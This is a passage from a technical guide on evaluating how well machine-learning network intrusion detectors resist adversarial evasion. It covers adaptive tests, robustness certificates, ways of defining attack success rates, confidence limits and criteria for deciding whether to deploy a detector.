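To test a defence that includes a second detector, the tester needs the combined objective above. If that detector flags unusual values, the tester favours alterations with common values. If it flags disagreement among classifiers, the tester searches for flows that all the classifiers confidently label benign.

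Probe monitoring changes how the attacker searches more than it changes the final traffic. The tester can develop the attack mostly on a surrogate model, use live probes only to check the result, and measure the attack success rate reached before the monitor responds. NetMasquerade's success rose steeply between 200 and 1,000 probes, so the result can depend on how many probes the monitor allows. For a defence that adds noise to the features, such as AFP, the tester should assume that the attacker repeats probes and averages the responses.

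### Signs that a test is too weak

A low ASR can come from a strong defence or a poor attack. Success should not fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows everything a smaller one does, so a fall suggests a poor attack. Testing with a very large budget is especially informative. The toy password guesser can always obtain a benign label by waiting long enough, so a search that fails with unlimited delay must have a fault. Some real attacks cannot always succeed, even with a very large budget. A flood, for example, has to keep enough bandwidth to do harm.

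Extra knowledge should not hurt an attacker, who can always ignore it. But in the tests on Kitsune by Han and colleagues, slightly less of the SSDP flood evaded detection when the attacker knew all the features than when the attacker knew 75% of them. The search for evasive traffic must therefore have missed a better attack.

The same study's comparison with an earlier white-box attack is a more serious example. The earlier attack used the classifier's output to guide similar changes to the traffic. Both attackers knew the features, but only the white-box attacker had access to the classifier. The table gives the share of originally detected traffic that evaded four detectors using Kitsune's packet-level features.

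| Traffic and classifier | Random delays | White-box attack | Han and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, neural network | 4.72% | 10.59% | 45.15% |
| Botnet, isolation forest | 0.16% | 0.52% | 33.63% |
| DDoS, support vector machine | 18.20% | 35.19% | 79.55% |
| DDoS, isolation forest | 12.99% | 0.0% | 17.71% |

A defender who had run only the white-box attack on the neural network might have reported a worst-case evasion rate of about 11%, when an attacker with less access could reach 45%. In the last row, even random delays evaded detection more often than the white-box attack.

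The isolation forest probably hindered attacks for much the same reason as thermometer encoding. Han and colleagues note that classifiers without continuous outputs, such as this one, are difficult to attack by optimisation. They used the smooth scores from their surrogate to find the target rows described earlier. Using these targets instead of ordinary benign rows greatly increased evasion in some cases. For the fuzzing traffic against Kitsune, the increase was more than 90%, with no change in the attacker's budget.

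An attacker might exceed even the 45%, because Han and colleagues mostly used default search settings and did not try to maximise the evasion rate. They also found that longer searches tended to work better, so a tester should keep extending the search until the ASR stops rising.

### An attack that adapts to something else

An attack described as adaptive may adapt to something other than the defence. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, June 2025) presents an attack that adapts its choice of features to the detector's side effects. The attacker makes small random changes to traffic and monitors the detector's response time, processor use, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. The attacker then uses statistical tests to look for sudden shifts in these measurements and for the traffic features that might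 have caused them.

This process selected four features: duration, total packets, bytes per second and packets per second. The attack then changed those features in traffic sent to a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Recall, the share of malicious flows that the detector caught, fell from 97% to 44%.

Ennaji and colleagues emphasise the fall in accuracy from 99.25% to 48%, but this comparison is misleading. Their precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that the share of malicious flows rose from about one in eight before the attack to about half afterwards, and that the detector then flagged nearly half of the benign flows. The published procedure changes every flow in the data, which could explain this, but a real attacker usually could not alter other people's traffic. The procedure also changes totals and rates separately, so some altered rows may describe flows that could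 not exist.

The researchers then tested whether a separate isolation forest could detect the altered traffic. It caught only 16%, and they concluded that the attack is practically undetectable. But they had trained the forest on both benign and altered traffic. An isolation forest flags unusual samples, and altered traffic is less unusual if the training data already contains it. Their result therefore gives little information about other detectors.

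The attack did not adapt to the isolation forest, which the researchers added afterwards. An adaptive test would have rerun the attack with the isolation forest's score in its objective. Ennaji and colleagues call the setting strictly black-box, but someone outside the network could not normally see the detector's processor or memory use.

### What a robustness certificate proves

Even a good adaptive test can miss an attack. Han and colleagues point out that a successful attack sets an upper limit on a detector's robustness, whereas a mathematical proof sets a lower limit. One such proof, a robustness certificate, guarantees that the detector will give a particular flow the same label after any change within a stated region.

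Most certificates for traffic classifiers use randomised smoothing, a method that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed for image classifiers. The detector makes many copies of a feature row, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label has a share p_A of more than half, the result cannot change as long as the attacker moves the row by no more than:

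R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance moved is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the features. In practice, p_A is a cautious estimate from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector, so a defender who computes certificates but keeps using the original classifier does not get this protection.

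For the toy classifier, the password guesser's row has a scaled packet rate of 0.20 and a scaled byte rate of 0.30. With σ = 0.1, about 90% of the noisy copies trigger an alert, which gives a certified radius of 0.127. The delay that stretches the flow to 4 seconds lowers the rates by 0.10 and 0.15, which moves the row a distance of 0.180. The certificate is correct, but the delayed flow is outside the certified region and evades detection. The certificate covers delays that stretch the flow to about 3.1 seconds, while the example specification allows 4.

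A certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same. If the detector already labels a malicious flow benign, a large radius means it will keep making that mistake after small changes to the flow.

### Certificates designed for traffic

Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every feature, although a change of 0.1 may matter far more for one feature than for another. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fits the noise to each feature and to the classifier's decision boundary, which produces larger certified regions. For Kitsune on botnet data, the mean certified radius rose from 0.20 with ordinary smoothing to 0.42 with BARS.

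The Kitsune certificates cover benign samples, so they bound how much ordinary traffic can vary without causing a false alarm. They do not show how far an attacker would have to alter a malicious flow to evade detection. Wang and colleagues also certified malicious flows for ACID, a classifier that identifies types of attack. The mean certified radius was 0.15 for FTP password guessing, 0.19 for a distributed flood and 0.51 for a botnet.

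Speed could be a problem. Certifying 1,000 Kitsune samples took about 20 seconds on a computer with a powerful graphics card, or roughly 50 packets a second. A busy link carries far more, so a defender would probably have to certify only some of the traffic or use more hardware.

Wang and colleagues also tried retraining ACID on rows with BARS noise. When attackers could change each feature by up to 0.2, the success rate of projected gradient descent (PGD) fell from 100% to 40.06%. The success rate of Blind Adversarial Perturbations, which generates its changes with a neural network, fell only from 100% to 84.75%. These are test results in feature space and carry no guarantee. They also come from the FTP traffic in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which *NetSentry* found to contain no password guesses.

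Wang and colleagues also treated a small certified radius as a sign of evasion. This caught every altered botnet flow in their test, and about 95% of the flows it flagged were altered. But the attack was designed only to change ACID's label. An adaptive attacker would look for an altered flow that ACID labels benign with a large radius, so the test needs to include the radius in the attack's objective.

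### Why real traffic can leave the certified region

A certificate may cover only some of the detector's features. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies detectors that give flow features to a language model as text. The method adds noise only to features that the attacker can set directly. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has 14 of these, including the sender's packet count, byte count and connection flags.

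Limiting the noise to the 14 features made the certificates more useful by Li's measures. The detector returned no certified answer for 8% of flows, compared with up to 68% when the noise affected every feature. In most of the tests, the detectors certified few flows unless they were trained on noisy rows.

But the certificate holds only if all the other features stay the same, and real changes to traffic rarely meet that condition. Delaying packets alters the average gap and the flow rates, which Li classifies as only indirectly controllable and excludes for this dataset. Adding a packet changes the sender's packet count, which the certificate covers, but also the flow's packet rate. In both cases, the altered flow falls outside the guarantee, however small the change.

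The size of the region can also be misleading. In Li's scaling, adding or removing one packet changes the packet-count feature by at most 0.0001, so a typical guarantee allows thousands of extra packets if nothing else changes. Switching a connection flag on or off might take only one packet, but it changes that feature by 1.0. The median certified radius was between about 0.45 and 0.96, depending on the noise, so for most flows the guarantee does not cover a change to even one flag.

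Li relates the radius to a limit on each feature. Changing all 14 features by 0.05 moves a flow by 0.05 × √14 = 0.187, so a flow with a radius of at least 0.187 is safe from any change within that limit. Between 55% and 100% of flows met this standard on two of the three datasets, depending on the model and settings. With a limit of 0.15 per feature, the required radius would be 0.56, but at Li's lowest noise level, with 200 noisy copies per flow, the method cannot certify a radius above about 0.46 even if every copy gets the same label. Li warns against treating the method as a full certificate for the per-feature limits.

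*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the mismatch between features and traffic more directly. Yan and colleagues argue that earlier certificates give limited protection because attackers combine padding and delays with inserted packets. Their method creates the noisy copies using all three kinds of change and derives the guaranteed region from them. They report much stronger guarantees than earlier methods on six traffic-analysis models and two datasets.

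A guarantee is easier to compare with an attacker specification when it is expressed as padding, delays and extra packets. If the specification allows 20% more packets and twice the duration, the defender can check whether the guarantee for a 40-packet, 2-second flow covers 8 extra packets and 2 seconds of delay combined. Flows whose guarantee does not cover the allowed changes still need an adaptive test.

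## Measuring the attacker's remaining success

An adaptive test counts the altered flows that get past the detector. Researchers turn that count into a percentage in several ways, so the same test can give 36%, 40% or 46%. None of these percentages is the chance that a whole attack succeeds, which also depends on how many flows the attack needs and whether they tend to pass or fail together.

### One test, several rates

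Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious flows. An attacker then alters all 1,000, and the detector catches only 540, all of which it had caught before.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all altered flows missed | 460 / 1,000 | 46% |
| Share of originally detected flows that now evade | 360 / 900 | 40% |
| Fall in recall | 90% − 54% | 36 points |

Alatawi calls the first measure the attack success rate (ASR). *Investigating Resistance of Deep Learning-based IDS against Adversaries using min-max Optimization* (2019) calls it the evasion rate, and *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the false-negative rate. In *TAD*, Debicha and colleagues describe an attack's success rate as the difference between the model's performance before and after the attack, which is 36 points here if performance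 means recall. The ASR used by elShehaby and Matrawy would also be 36%, because they divide the 360 new misses by all 1,000 attempts.

The 46% measures how much altered traffic gets through, including 100 flows that the detector would have missed anyway. The 40% measures how often alteration hides a flow that the detector would otherwise have caught. On its own, the second measure can make a poor detector look good. If a detector caught 500 flows before alteration and 450 afterwards, only 10% of the flows it first detected would evade it, but it would miss 55% of all the altered attacks.

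Some studies also count benign flows. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) defines ASR as the share of correctly classified samples, benign ones included, that the classifier gets wrong after alteration. If the example detector also classified 9,000 benign flows correctly and got 90 of them wrong after alteration, the ASR would be 450 out of 9,900, or 4.5%, although 40% of the detected attacks now evade the detector. The paper therefore gives a separate "Evasion ASR" for attack traffic only, which averaged between 0.39 and 0.78 for transferred samples, depending on the dataset.

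Wu and colleagues normally count invalid flows, which no longer work after being altered, as failed evasions. If 200 of 1,000 altered flows are invalid and 300 of the valid ones evade, the success rate is 30%, or 37.5% if the invalid flows are left out. The higher figure is closer to what an attacker could achieve by checking each flow before sending it. Wu and colleagues' untargeted success rate also counts any change of label as a success. This would be misleading for an intrusion detector, because a flood labelled as a port scan still triggers an alert.

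*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found papers that used "detection rate" to mean recall, precision, the share of benign traffic classified correctly, or something close to accuracy. If the example test also contained 9,000 unaltered benign flows and the detector flagged 60 of them, these would be 54%, 90%, 99.3% and 94.8% respectively. Only recall shows that the detector missed nearly half of the altered attacks.

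### Han and colleagues' three measures

Han and colleagues measure evasion in three ways. In their tests on Kitsune, they count packets because Kitsune scores each one separately. We can apply their formulas to the example by treating its 1,000 flows as packets and supposing that the attacker also adds 200 packets, of which the detector flags 45.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious traffic evasion rate (MER) | 1 − (original packets flagged after alteration) / (packets flagged before) | 1 − 540/900 = 40% |
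| Detection evasion rate (DER) | 1 − (original and added packets flagged after alteration) / (packets flagged before) | 1 − 585/900 = 35% |
| Probability decline rate (PDR) | 1 − average of (score after / score before) | Depends on the scores |

DER is lower than MER because added packets can trigger alerts. If the attacker added 500 packets and the detector flagged 400 of them, DER would be −4%, meaning the disguised attack caused more alerts than the original. In Han and colleagues' tests, the gap between MER and DER was under 3% in most cases, so the added packets usually triggered few alerts.

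MER compares totals and does not follow individual packets. Suppose the detector had missed 20 of the 540 flagged packets before alteration. Then 380 of the original 900 packets (42%) have escaped, but MER is still 40%. A tester who records the result for each packet can report both figures.

PDR measures how far the scores fall. If one packet's score drops from 10 to 2 and another's from 5 to 4, the drops are 80% and 20%, so PDR is their average, 50%. With an alert threshold of 1, both packets still trigger alerts and MER is zero. MER shows what happens at the threshold a detector actually uses, which PDR can't show. The distributed flood described earlier had a PDR of 99.99%, but much of it still triggered alerts. Han and colleagues nonetheless consider PDR more accurate, because MER depends heavily on the threshold.

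PDR can also understate how much an attacker loses by not knowing the features. Han and colleagues state that this lack of knowledge reduced PDR by no more than 20%. For the port scan, however, their table shows that PDR fell by 28 percentage points, from 54.57% to 26.32%, and MER fell by 62 points.

A packet-level rate is also a poor measure of whether an attack goes unnoticed. MER for password guessing was about 72%, so a flow of 40 detectable packets would still contain about 11 that triggered alerts.

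### From a rate to an outcome

If each try evades with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that all of them succeed is p^n.

With an evasion rate of 3%, an attacker who needs one success has about a 50% chance after 23 tries and a 90% chance after 76. On average, 32 tries fail before the first success, which gives the defender plenty of warning, but this helps only if someone responds in time.

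An attacker who needs every flow to evade detection is much less likely to succeed. If each flow has a 97% chance of evading, the chance that 100 flows all evade is 4.8%. For a 50% chance that all 100 evade, each flow would need to evade 99.3% of the time.

That calculation assumes that a single alert ends the attack. If analysts are busy with false alarms and act on only one alert in ten, each flow has a 0.3% chance of causing a response, and the attacker has a 74% chance of sending all 100 without one, even though the evasion rate is unchanged.

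### When one evasive variant works repeatedly

In real attacks, attempts are seldom independent. A deterministic detector always gives identical features the same score, so copies of one flow either all pass or all fail. The next table compares independent flows with flows that all share one result.

| Outcome | Independent flows | Flows that share one result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 23 evades, with a 3% rate | 50% | 3% |
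| All 100 evade, with a 97% rate | 4.8% | 97% |

An attacker with feedback can do better than either column suggests by trying different variants and then repeating one that works. Suppose that 3 of 100 variants evade the detector. An attacker who tries them in random order needs about 25 tries on average to find one of the three. Sending that variant another 1,000 times gives about 1,000 evasions in 1,025 flows. The test's average of 3% is accurate for the 100 variants, but it understates this attacker's success because the attacker has no reason to keep using the other 97.

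Researchers also look for such alterations deliberately. The attack in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses universal perturbations, each a single alteration meant to work on many samples.

Zhao and Hassan (2026) found an extreme case of shared failure in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. The detectors they tested represent machines as points and the connections between them as edges. In eight combinations of detector and dataset, the detector had caught at least some attack edges. Adding two carefully chosen edges hid all the caught attack edges in three of those combinations, and adding twenty did so in six. Altering each attack connection separately would not have revealed this, because one small change to the graph affected every score.

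A tester can measure how reusable successful variants are by resending each one at different times and from different machines. The tester should report how many distinct variants evaded the detector and how often each one did so again when resent.

### Scans, botnets and single intrusions

Zhao and Hassan also propose a campaign detection rate, the share of multi-step attacks in which the detector flags at least one event. Suppose a test contains one attack of 900 flows and nine attacks of 10 flows each. A detector that catches every flow of the large attack and nothing else has a per-flow recall of 91% but a campaign detection rate of 10%, while one that flags a single flow in each attack has a recall of 1% and a campaign detection rate of 100%. The false-alarm rate should be reported alongside this measure, because a detector that flags everything also scores 100%. The time of the first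 alert matters too, because an alert on the last step of an attack counts as much as one on the first.

For scanning, the calculation depends on whether the detector blocks what it flags or only raises alerts. If it blocks, the evasion rate is roughly the share of the scan that gets through, so a scanner with a 40% rate would find about 40% of the open ports. If it only raises alerts, a scanner who wants to stay unnoticed needs every probe to evade detection. Han and colleagues' port scan sent 4,810 probes. If the probes evaded or failed independently, at least one would almost certainly trigger an alert. But a scanner's probes are nearly identical, so the column for flows that share one result is closer to reality.

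Botnet traffic also has to evade detection many times. An infected machine that contacts its server every hour makes 168 contacts in a week. If each contact independently had a 97% chance of evading detection, the machine would have a 0.6% chance of getting through the week without an alert. But the results are probably not independent, because the same program sends similar traffic each time. Once its operator finds a variant that evades detection, every infected machine can use it. A defender should therefore replay a week of contacts for each variant and count the variants that cause no alerts, instead of averaging the evasion rate over contacts.

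The probability of at least one success suits a single intrusion, because the attacker needs only one malicious connection to reach a vulnerable service and can often try again with a different variant. If the first failure gets the attacker blocked, the single-try rate applies instead. Once inside, the attacker usually makes more connections, any of which may trigger an alert, so the defender should then evaluate the whole campaign.

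### How much a small test can show

A test in which nothing evades does not prove that the evasion rate is zero. If the true rate were p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 300 trials succeeds, the limit is 0.99%, which is close to the approximation 3/n. At a true rate of 1%, an attacker making independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, so 300 trials without a success don't rule out success by a patient attacker. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

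Counts above zero are uncertain as well. If 9 of 300 altered flows evade, the measured rate is 3%, but a standard 95% interval (Wilson's method) runs from 1.6% to 5.6%. A second defence that let 12 flows through might be no worse than the first.

These limits hold only if the trials are independent. Three hundred altered flows from 10 attack sessions may behave more like 10 trials than 300, because flows from one session resemble each other. With 10 trials and no successes, the upper limit is 26%. Testers should count sessions as well as flows, and can calculate the limit both ways.

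The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Running the same weak search 3,000 times gives a more precise estimate of that search's success rate, but does not show how often a better search would succeed.

### What averages hide

An overall attack success rate (ASR) depends on the mix of attacks in the test. Suppose a test contains 900 denial-of-service flows, 10% of which evade the detector, and 100 port-scan flows, 70% of which evade it. The ASR is 16% if every flow counts equally and 40% if the two classes count equally. Either figure would mislead a defender worried about scans, because both are far below the 70% rate for that class.

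*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* claims F1 losses of up to 78% for reconnaissance, which covers scans and sweeps, but only 0.04% for brute-force password guessing. It defines the loss as F1 before the attack minus F1 afterwards, so these figures should be percentage points. The distinction hardly matters for reconnaissance, because its classes started with F1 scores between 0.965 and 1, and a loss of either 78 points or 78% would leave about 0.2.

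The distinction matters much more for rare classes. The study's convolutional network had an F1 of 0.343 for UDP floods, so it could lose at most 34 points under attack, less than half the reconnaissance figure. The study's random forest had an F1 of zero for ARP spoofing, in which one machine impersonates another on the local network, even before the attack. That score could not fall further, so ranking classes by points lost would make ARP spoofing look perfectly robust even though the forest never detected it.

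The test set also contained only one ARP spoofing flow. The convolutional network must have detected it, because its F1 score for that class was 0.041 and any score above zero requires a correct detection. The score is low because the network also labelled about 47 other flows as ARP spoofing. After a single failed attempt, the 95% upper confidence limit on the evasion rate is 95%, so this result provides almost no information about evasion.

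The headline figures also come without a stated classifier, attack or perturbation limit, and the results section ranks the traffic classes differently. In that section, F1 fell most for benign traffic in both neural networks, to around 0.2 at the largest limit, and fell moderately for reconnaissance. The researchers altered benign flows as well as malicious ones, all in feature space. A fall in F1 is also not the same as an evasion rate, because F1 falls when the classifier mistakes one kind of scan for another but still raises an alert.

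The random forest's overall scores do not establish how many malicious flows evaded detection. Under one evasion attack, its accuracy was 26.6% and its weighted F1 was 0.112. A forest that labelled every flow benign would have scored 26.9% and 0.114, so nearly all of the malicious flows may have evaded detection. But the paper also reports that the forest essentially failed to classify benign traffic, which is inconsistent with it labelling nearly every flow benign. An ASR for each class would have resolved this contradiction.

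Averaging over budgets can also hide how much a defence helps at a particular budget. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) summarises attack success at several perturbation budgets by the average height of the curve. Repairing altered rows to satisfy protocol rules lowered this average from 64.09% to 57.86% for the fast gradient sign method, a fall of 6.2 percentage points, or 9.7% in relative terms. At a budget of 0.1, however, success fell by 12.2 points. A defender who has already set the attacker's budget should use the result at that budget.

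A report should give the maximum size of the attacker's changes as well as the average. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025), which studies detectors for networks inside vehicles, takes the largest change to any field in each packet and averages it over all packets. If 90 packets change by 0.01 and 10 change by 0.5, the average is only 0.059, but the changes to those 10 packets might stop the attack from working or exceed the attacker's limits.

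### Combining measures in one index

Alatawi combines three measures in a Robustness Index:

RI = (balanced accuracy + macro-F1 − ASR + 1) / 3

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy are both calculated on a test set that includes altered attacks. The index runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Very different detectors can get the same score. Suppose half of a test set is benign and half malicious, and the attacker has altered 30% of the malicious flows.

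| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Benign flows flagged | 1% | 14% |
| Unaltered attacks missed | 0% | 0% |
| Altered attacks missed (ASR) | 10% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Robustness Index | 0.953 | 0.953 |

Detector B stops every altered attack but raises 14 times as many false alarms, which would make it unusable on most busy networks. Detector A may be usable if the defender can tolerate an ASR of 10%. The index rates them equally because it gives fixed, equal weights to measures whose importance varies between networks.

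A useless detector can score fairly well on the index. With the mix of traffic in Alatawi's test set, a detector that flagged every flow would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, a macro-F1 of 0.23 and an ASR of zero, giving an index of 0.58. The fifteen undefended detectors averaged 0.68.

The index also counts evasion more than once, because an altered attack that gets through raises ASR and lowers both balanced accuracy and macro-F1. The defended detectors sort traffic into three classes (normal, attack and adversarial), while the undefended ones use two. If a defended detector mistakes an altered attack for an ordinary one, its index falls even though it still raises an alert. The average of 0.68 without a defence and the 0.98 with the best defence therefore come from different classification tasks.

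That index of 0.98 is also based on the best defence's average ASR of 0.03. Using its ASR of 0.27 against ZOO instead, with the other two measures unchanged, would lower the index to 0.90. Alatawi reports the index alongside the separate measures and says it should not replace them. The index may help to shorten a long list of candidates, but a defender choosing between two detectors needs the separate figures.

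### What to report

A useful report gives a separate result for each class of attack, attacker and budget, and defines success. It should also include recall on the same flows before alteration, to show how many misses the attacker caused, and the share of unaltered benign flows that the detector flags at the same threshold. As *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* points out, false alarms do not change when the attacker alters only malicious traffic. The defender therefore needs to measure them only once for each detector and threshold, and again after adding a defence.

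The table below is an invented example for one defended detector. Each row uses 300 working attack flows from separate sessions, and ASR is the share of all 300 that the detector misses after alteration. The smaller budget allows a flow twice its original duration and 20% more packets, and the larger allows five times the duration and 50% more packets.

| Attack class | Attacker | Budget | Recall before alteration | ASR | 95% upper limit | Benign flows flagged |
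|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | Outsider, no feedback | Smaller | 95% | 15% | 19% | 0.2% |
| Password guessing | Outsider, 500 probes | Smaller | 95% | 40% | 45% | 0.2% |
| Password guessing | Outsider, 500 probes | Larger | 95% | 60% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Port scan | Outsider, no feedback | Smaller | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Botnet | Controls both ends, no feedback | Smaller | 99% | 3% | 5% | 0.2% |

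## Deciding whether to deploy

To judge whether a detector is good enough to use, the defender has to decide how much evasion, how many false alarms and how much delay the network can tolerate, and then compare the test results with those limits.

### An acceptance sheet

The sheet below uses invented figures to compare one detector with and without a defence, on a network with a million benign flows a day. The outsider tries password guessing, port scans and fuzzing, which count equally towards the attack success rate (ASR). The botnet operator controls both ends of each connection. All the samples are working attacks from adaptive tests. Each ASR is the upper end of its 95% interval, so that a defence is less likely to pass a small test by luck.

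| Measure | Limit | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, outsider without feedback | At most 20% | 48% | 16% |
| ASR, outsider with 500 probes | At most 50% | 88% | 45% |
| ASR, botnet operator without feedback | At most 10% | 62% | 38% |
| ASR, worst class of outside attack | At most 60% | 96% (port scan) | 57% (password guessing) |
| Recall on unaltered attacks | At least 95% | 98% | 96% |
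| False alarms a day | At most 250 | 200 | 240 |
| Delay per flow | At most 5 ms | 1 ms | 2 ms |

The detector fails all four evasion limits without the defence but only the botnet limit with it, and the extra false alarms and delay are acceptable. The defender could therefore deploy the defended detector against outside attacks and keep whatever currently looks for botnet traffic. The new detector's botnet alerts would still be useful, but the absence of an alert would be poor evidence that a machine is clean.

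If the defender wanted the detector mainly to find infected machines, the same results would be a reason not to deploy it. Getting 2,000 false alarms a day would be another reason, because analysts would soon stop reading the alerts.

### Where the limits come from

A missed attack matters less if something else is likely to catch it. If the detector and the other controls miss attacks independently, the limit is:

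highest acceptable ASR = share of attacks that may escape everything / share that the other controls miss

Suppose server logs miss 10% of outside attacks, and security software on the machines misses 50% of botnet infections. If the defender accepts that 5% of attacks by a probing outsider may escape both the detector and the logs, the detector can miss at most 0.05/0.10, or 50%, of those attacks. Attackers who do not probe are more common, so the defender accepts only 2% for them, which gives a limit of 20%. For the botnet, accepting 5% gives a limit of 0.05/0.50, or 10%. A detector that misses 38% of the altered botnet attacks could let 19% of them escape both the detector and the security software.

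The assumption that the detector and other controls miss attacks independently is often too optimistic. A password guesser who slows down to evade the detector may also stay under the limit of an account lockout rule that counts failed logins per minute. The defender can check by running the same altered attacks against both controls and counting those that escape both.

The false-alarm limit depends on how many alerts the staff can check. At five minutes per alert, three analysts working eight hours each can check 288 alerts a day, so a limit of 250 false alarms a day leaves some time for genuine alerts. The delay limit matters most if the detector holds each flow until it decides.

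The defender should set all these limits before testing. A team that has spent months on a detector and then sees 38% for botnets may be tempted to call 40% acceptable, even though the security software still misses half the infections. The team can change a limit that was wrong and record the reason. If it adjusts the detector after a failure, it needs new test samples, because repeated adjustments can fit the detector to the old ones.

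If the new detector would replace an existing one, the existing one should go through the same tests, because a new detector that fails a limit may still be better than the one in use.

### What official guidance settles

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and mitigations (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives no acceptable level of risk because that depends on the application. It describes three kinds of mitigation as resilient against evasion: adversarial training, randomised smoothing, and formal verification, which proves mathematically how a model behaves. All three involve trade-offs between robustness and accuracy and need extra computation, and formal verification does not yet scale well to large models.

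They also warn that results from different papers often cannot be compared, because the field lacks reliable benchmarks. They recommend evaluating a mitigation's effects on robustness, accuracy and other properties together. In most cases no trade-off is mathematically best, so an organisation has to decide which property to put first.

Vassilev and colleagues consider adversarial testing before deployment worthwhile even without guarantees, because it can rule out many attacks and make the rest too much effort for some attackers. They suggest organisations may need measures beyond testing where the stakes are high. For an intrusion detector, these could include the server logs and security software in the example.

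Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. A detector is not high-risk just because it uses machine learning, so its provider has to check the classification first. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems need an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions must state their accuracy. Cybersecurity measures should cover adversarial examples, the Act's term for inputs designed to make a model err. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists documented error rates and recorded robustness tests as evidence of compliance. A completed acceptance sheet could supply part of that evidence.

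### Scores from independent product tests

Buyers of commercial products can also consult independent tests. CyberRatings.org, a non-profit, publishes firewall tests carried out by NSS Labs. Its latest results, in *CyberRatings.org and NSS Labs Announce 2025 Enterprise Firewall Test Results* (2025), cover seven products and 5,752 evasion techniques in 53 categories. The overall scores, which also reflect how well the products blocked exploits and malware, ranged from 46.37% to 99.59%.

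The scoring heavily penalises a missed evasion. According to NSS Labs' *When Firewalls Fail Gracefully* (2025), Fortinet's firewall missed one variant and scored 60% for evasion resistance. Cisco's missed one critical technique and scored 40%, while Palo Alto Networks' failed in two categories and scored zero. If every variant counted equally, one miss in 5,752 would lower the score by less than 0.02 percentage points. NSS Labs justify the penalty by noting that attackers can reuse one working evasion to hide whole classes of exploits. An evasion resistance of 60% therefore does not mean that 40% of attacks get through, and it is not comparable with an ASR.

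Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks quickly fixed their products. *CyberRatings.org and NSS Labs Announce Follow-On Enterprise Firewall Results* (2025) reports that both then scored 100% for evasion resistance. Fortinet's overall score rose from 79.24% to 99.24% and Palo Alto Networks' from 46.37% to 96.07%, which implies that evasion resistance makes up about half of the overall score. The retests used the same method and datasets as the original test, so they confirm the fixes but do not show whether a new search would find evasions that get past the updated products.

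A good score can also become outdated. In *CyberRatings.org Announces Enterprise Firewall Test Results* (2024), a Palo Alto Networks model scored 96.36%. It was a different model from the one that scored 46.37%, so the comparison is loose, but NSS Labs describe a cycle in which vendors build strong protection against evasion and later neglect it or break it with new features.

The successful evasions exploited how the firewalls handled network and transport protocols, much like those Ptacek and Newsham described in 1998. A firewall could resist all of them and still contain a learned classifier that a few traffic delays would mislead, so a buyer who relies on that classifier still needs an acceptance sheet for it.

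The false-alarm scores need similar care. Cisco's firewall classified 80% of the benign samples correctly, and NSS Labs infers that it wrongly blocked a fifth of legitimate traffic. That would be 200,000 flows a day on the example network. The estimate holds only if the network's traffic resembles the test's 6,481 benign samples. A buyer can check the estimate by running the product on their own traffic.

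### From the laboratory to full use

A detector that passes its offline test can go into use in stages, so that mistakes affect only part of the network.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | The detector scores recorded and altered traffic | ASR for each attacker, recall, processing time |
| Silent running | It scores live traffic beside the existing detector, but nobody acts on its alerts | False alarms at real volume, delays under load, disagreements with the existing detector |
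| Limited use | Analysts act on its alerts for some machines or attack classes | Whether analysts understand the alerts and can keep up |
| Full use | It covers the whole network | Problems with rare traffic, and how attackers respond |

Silent running should last long enough to include unusual but harmless activity, such as monthly backups. Each stage should have its own limits, such as the 250 false alarms a day, and a way to return to the previous stage.

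Switching from alerts to automatic blocking deserves a separate decision, because blocking can show outsiders which traffic gets through. In the example, the relevant ASR could then rise from 16% to 45%. Retiring the old detector could also let more attacks through, because it may catch some that the new one misses.

A period without alerts does not show that nobody evaded the detector, because successful evasion produces no alert. Vassilev and colleagues say that recognising that a model is under attack is an unsolved problem, and cite Tramèr's proof that detecting altered inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly.

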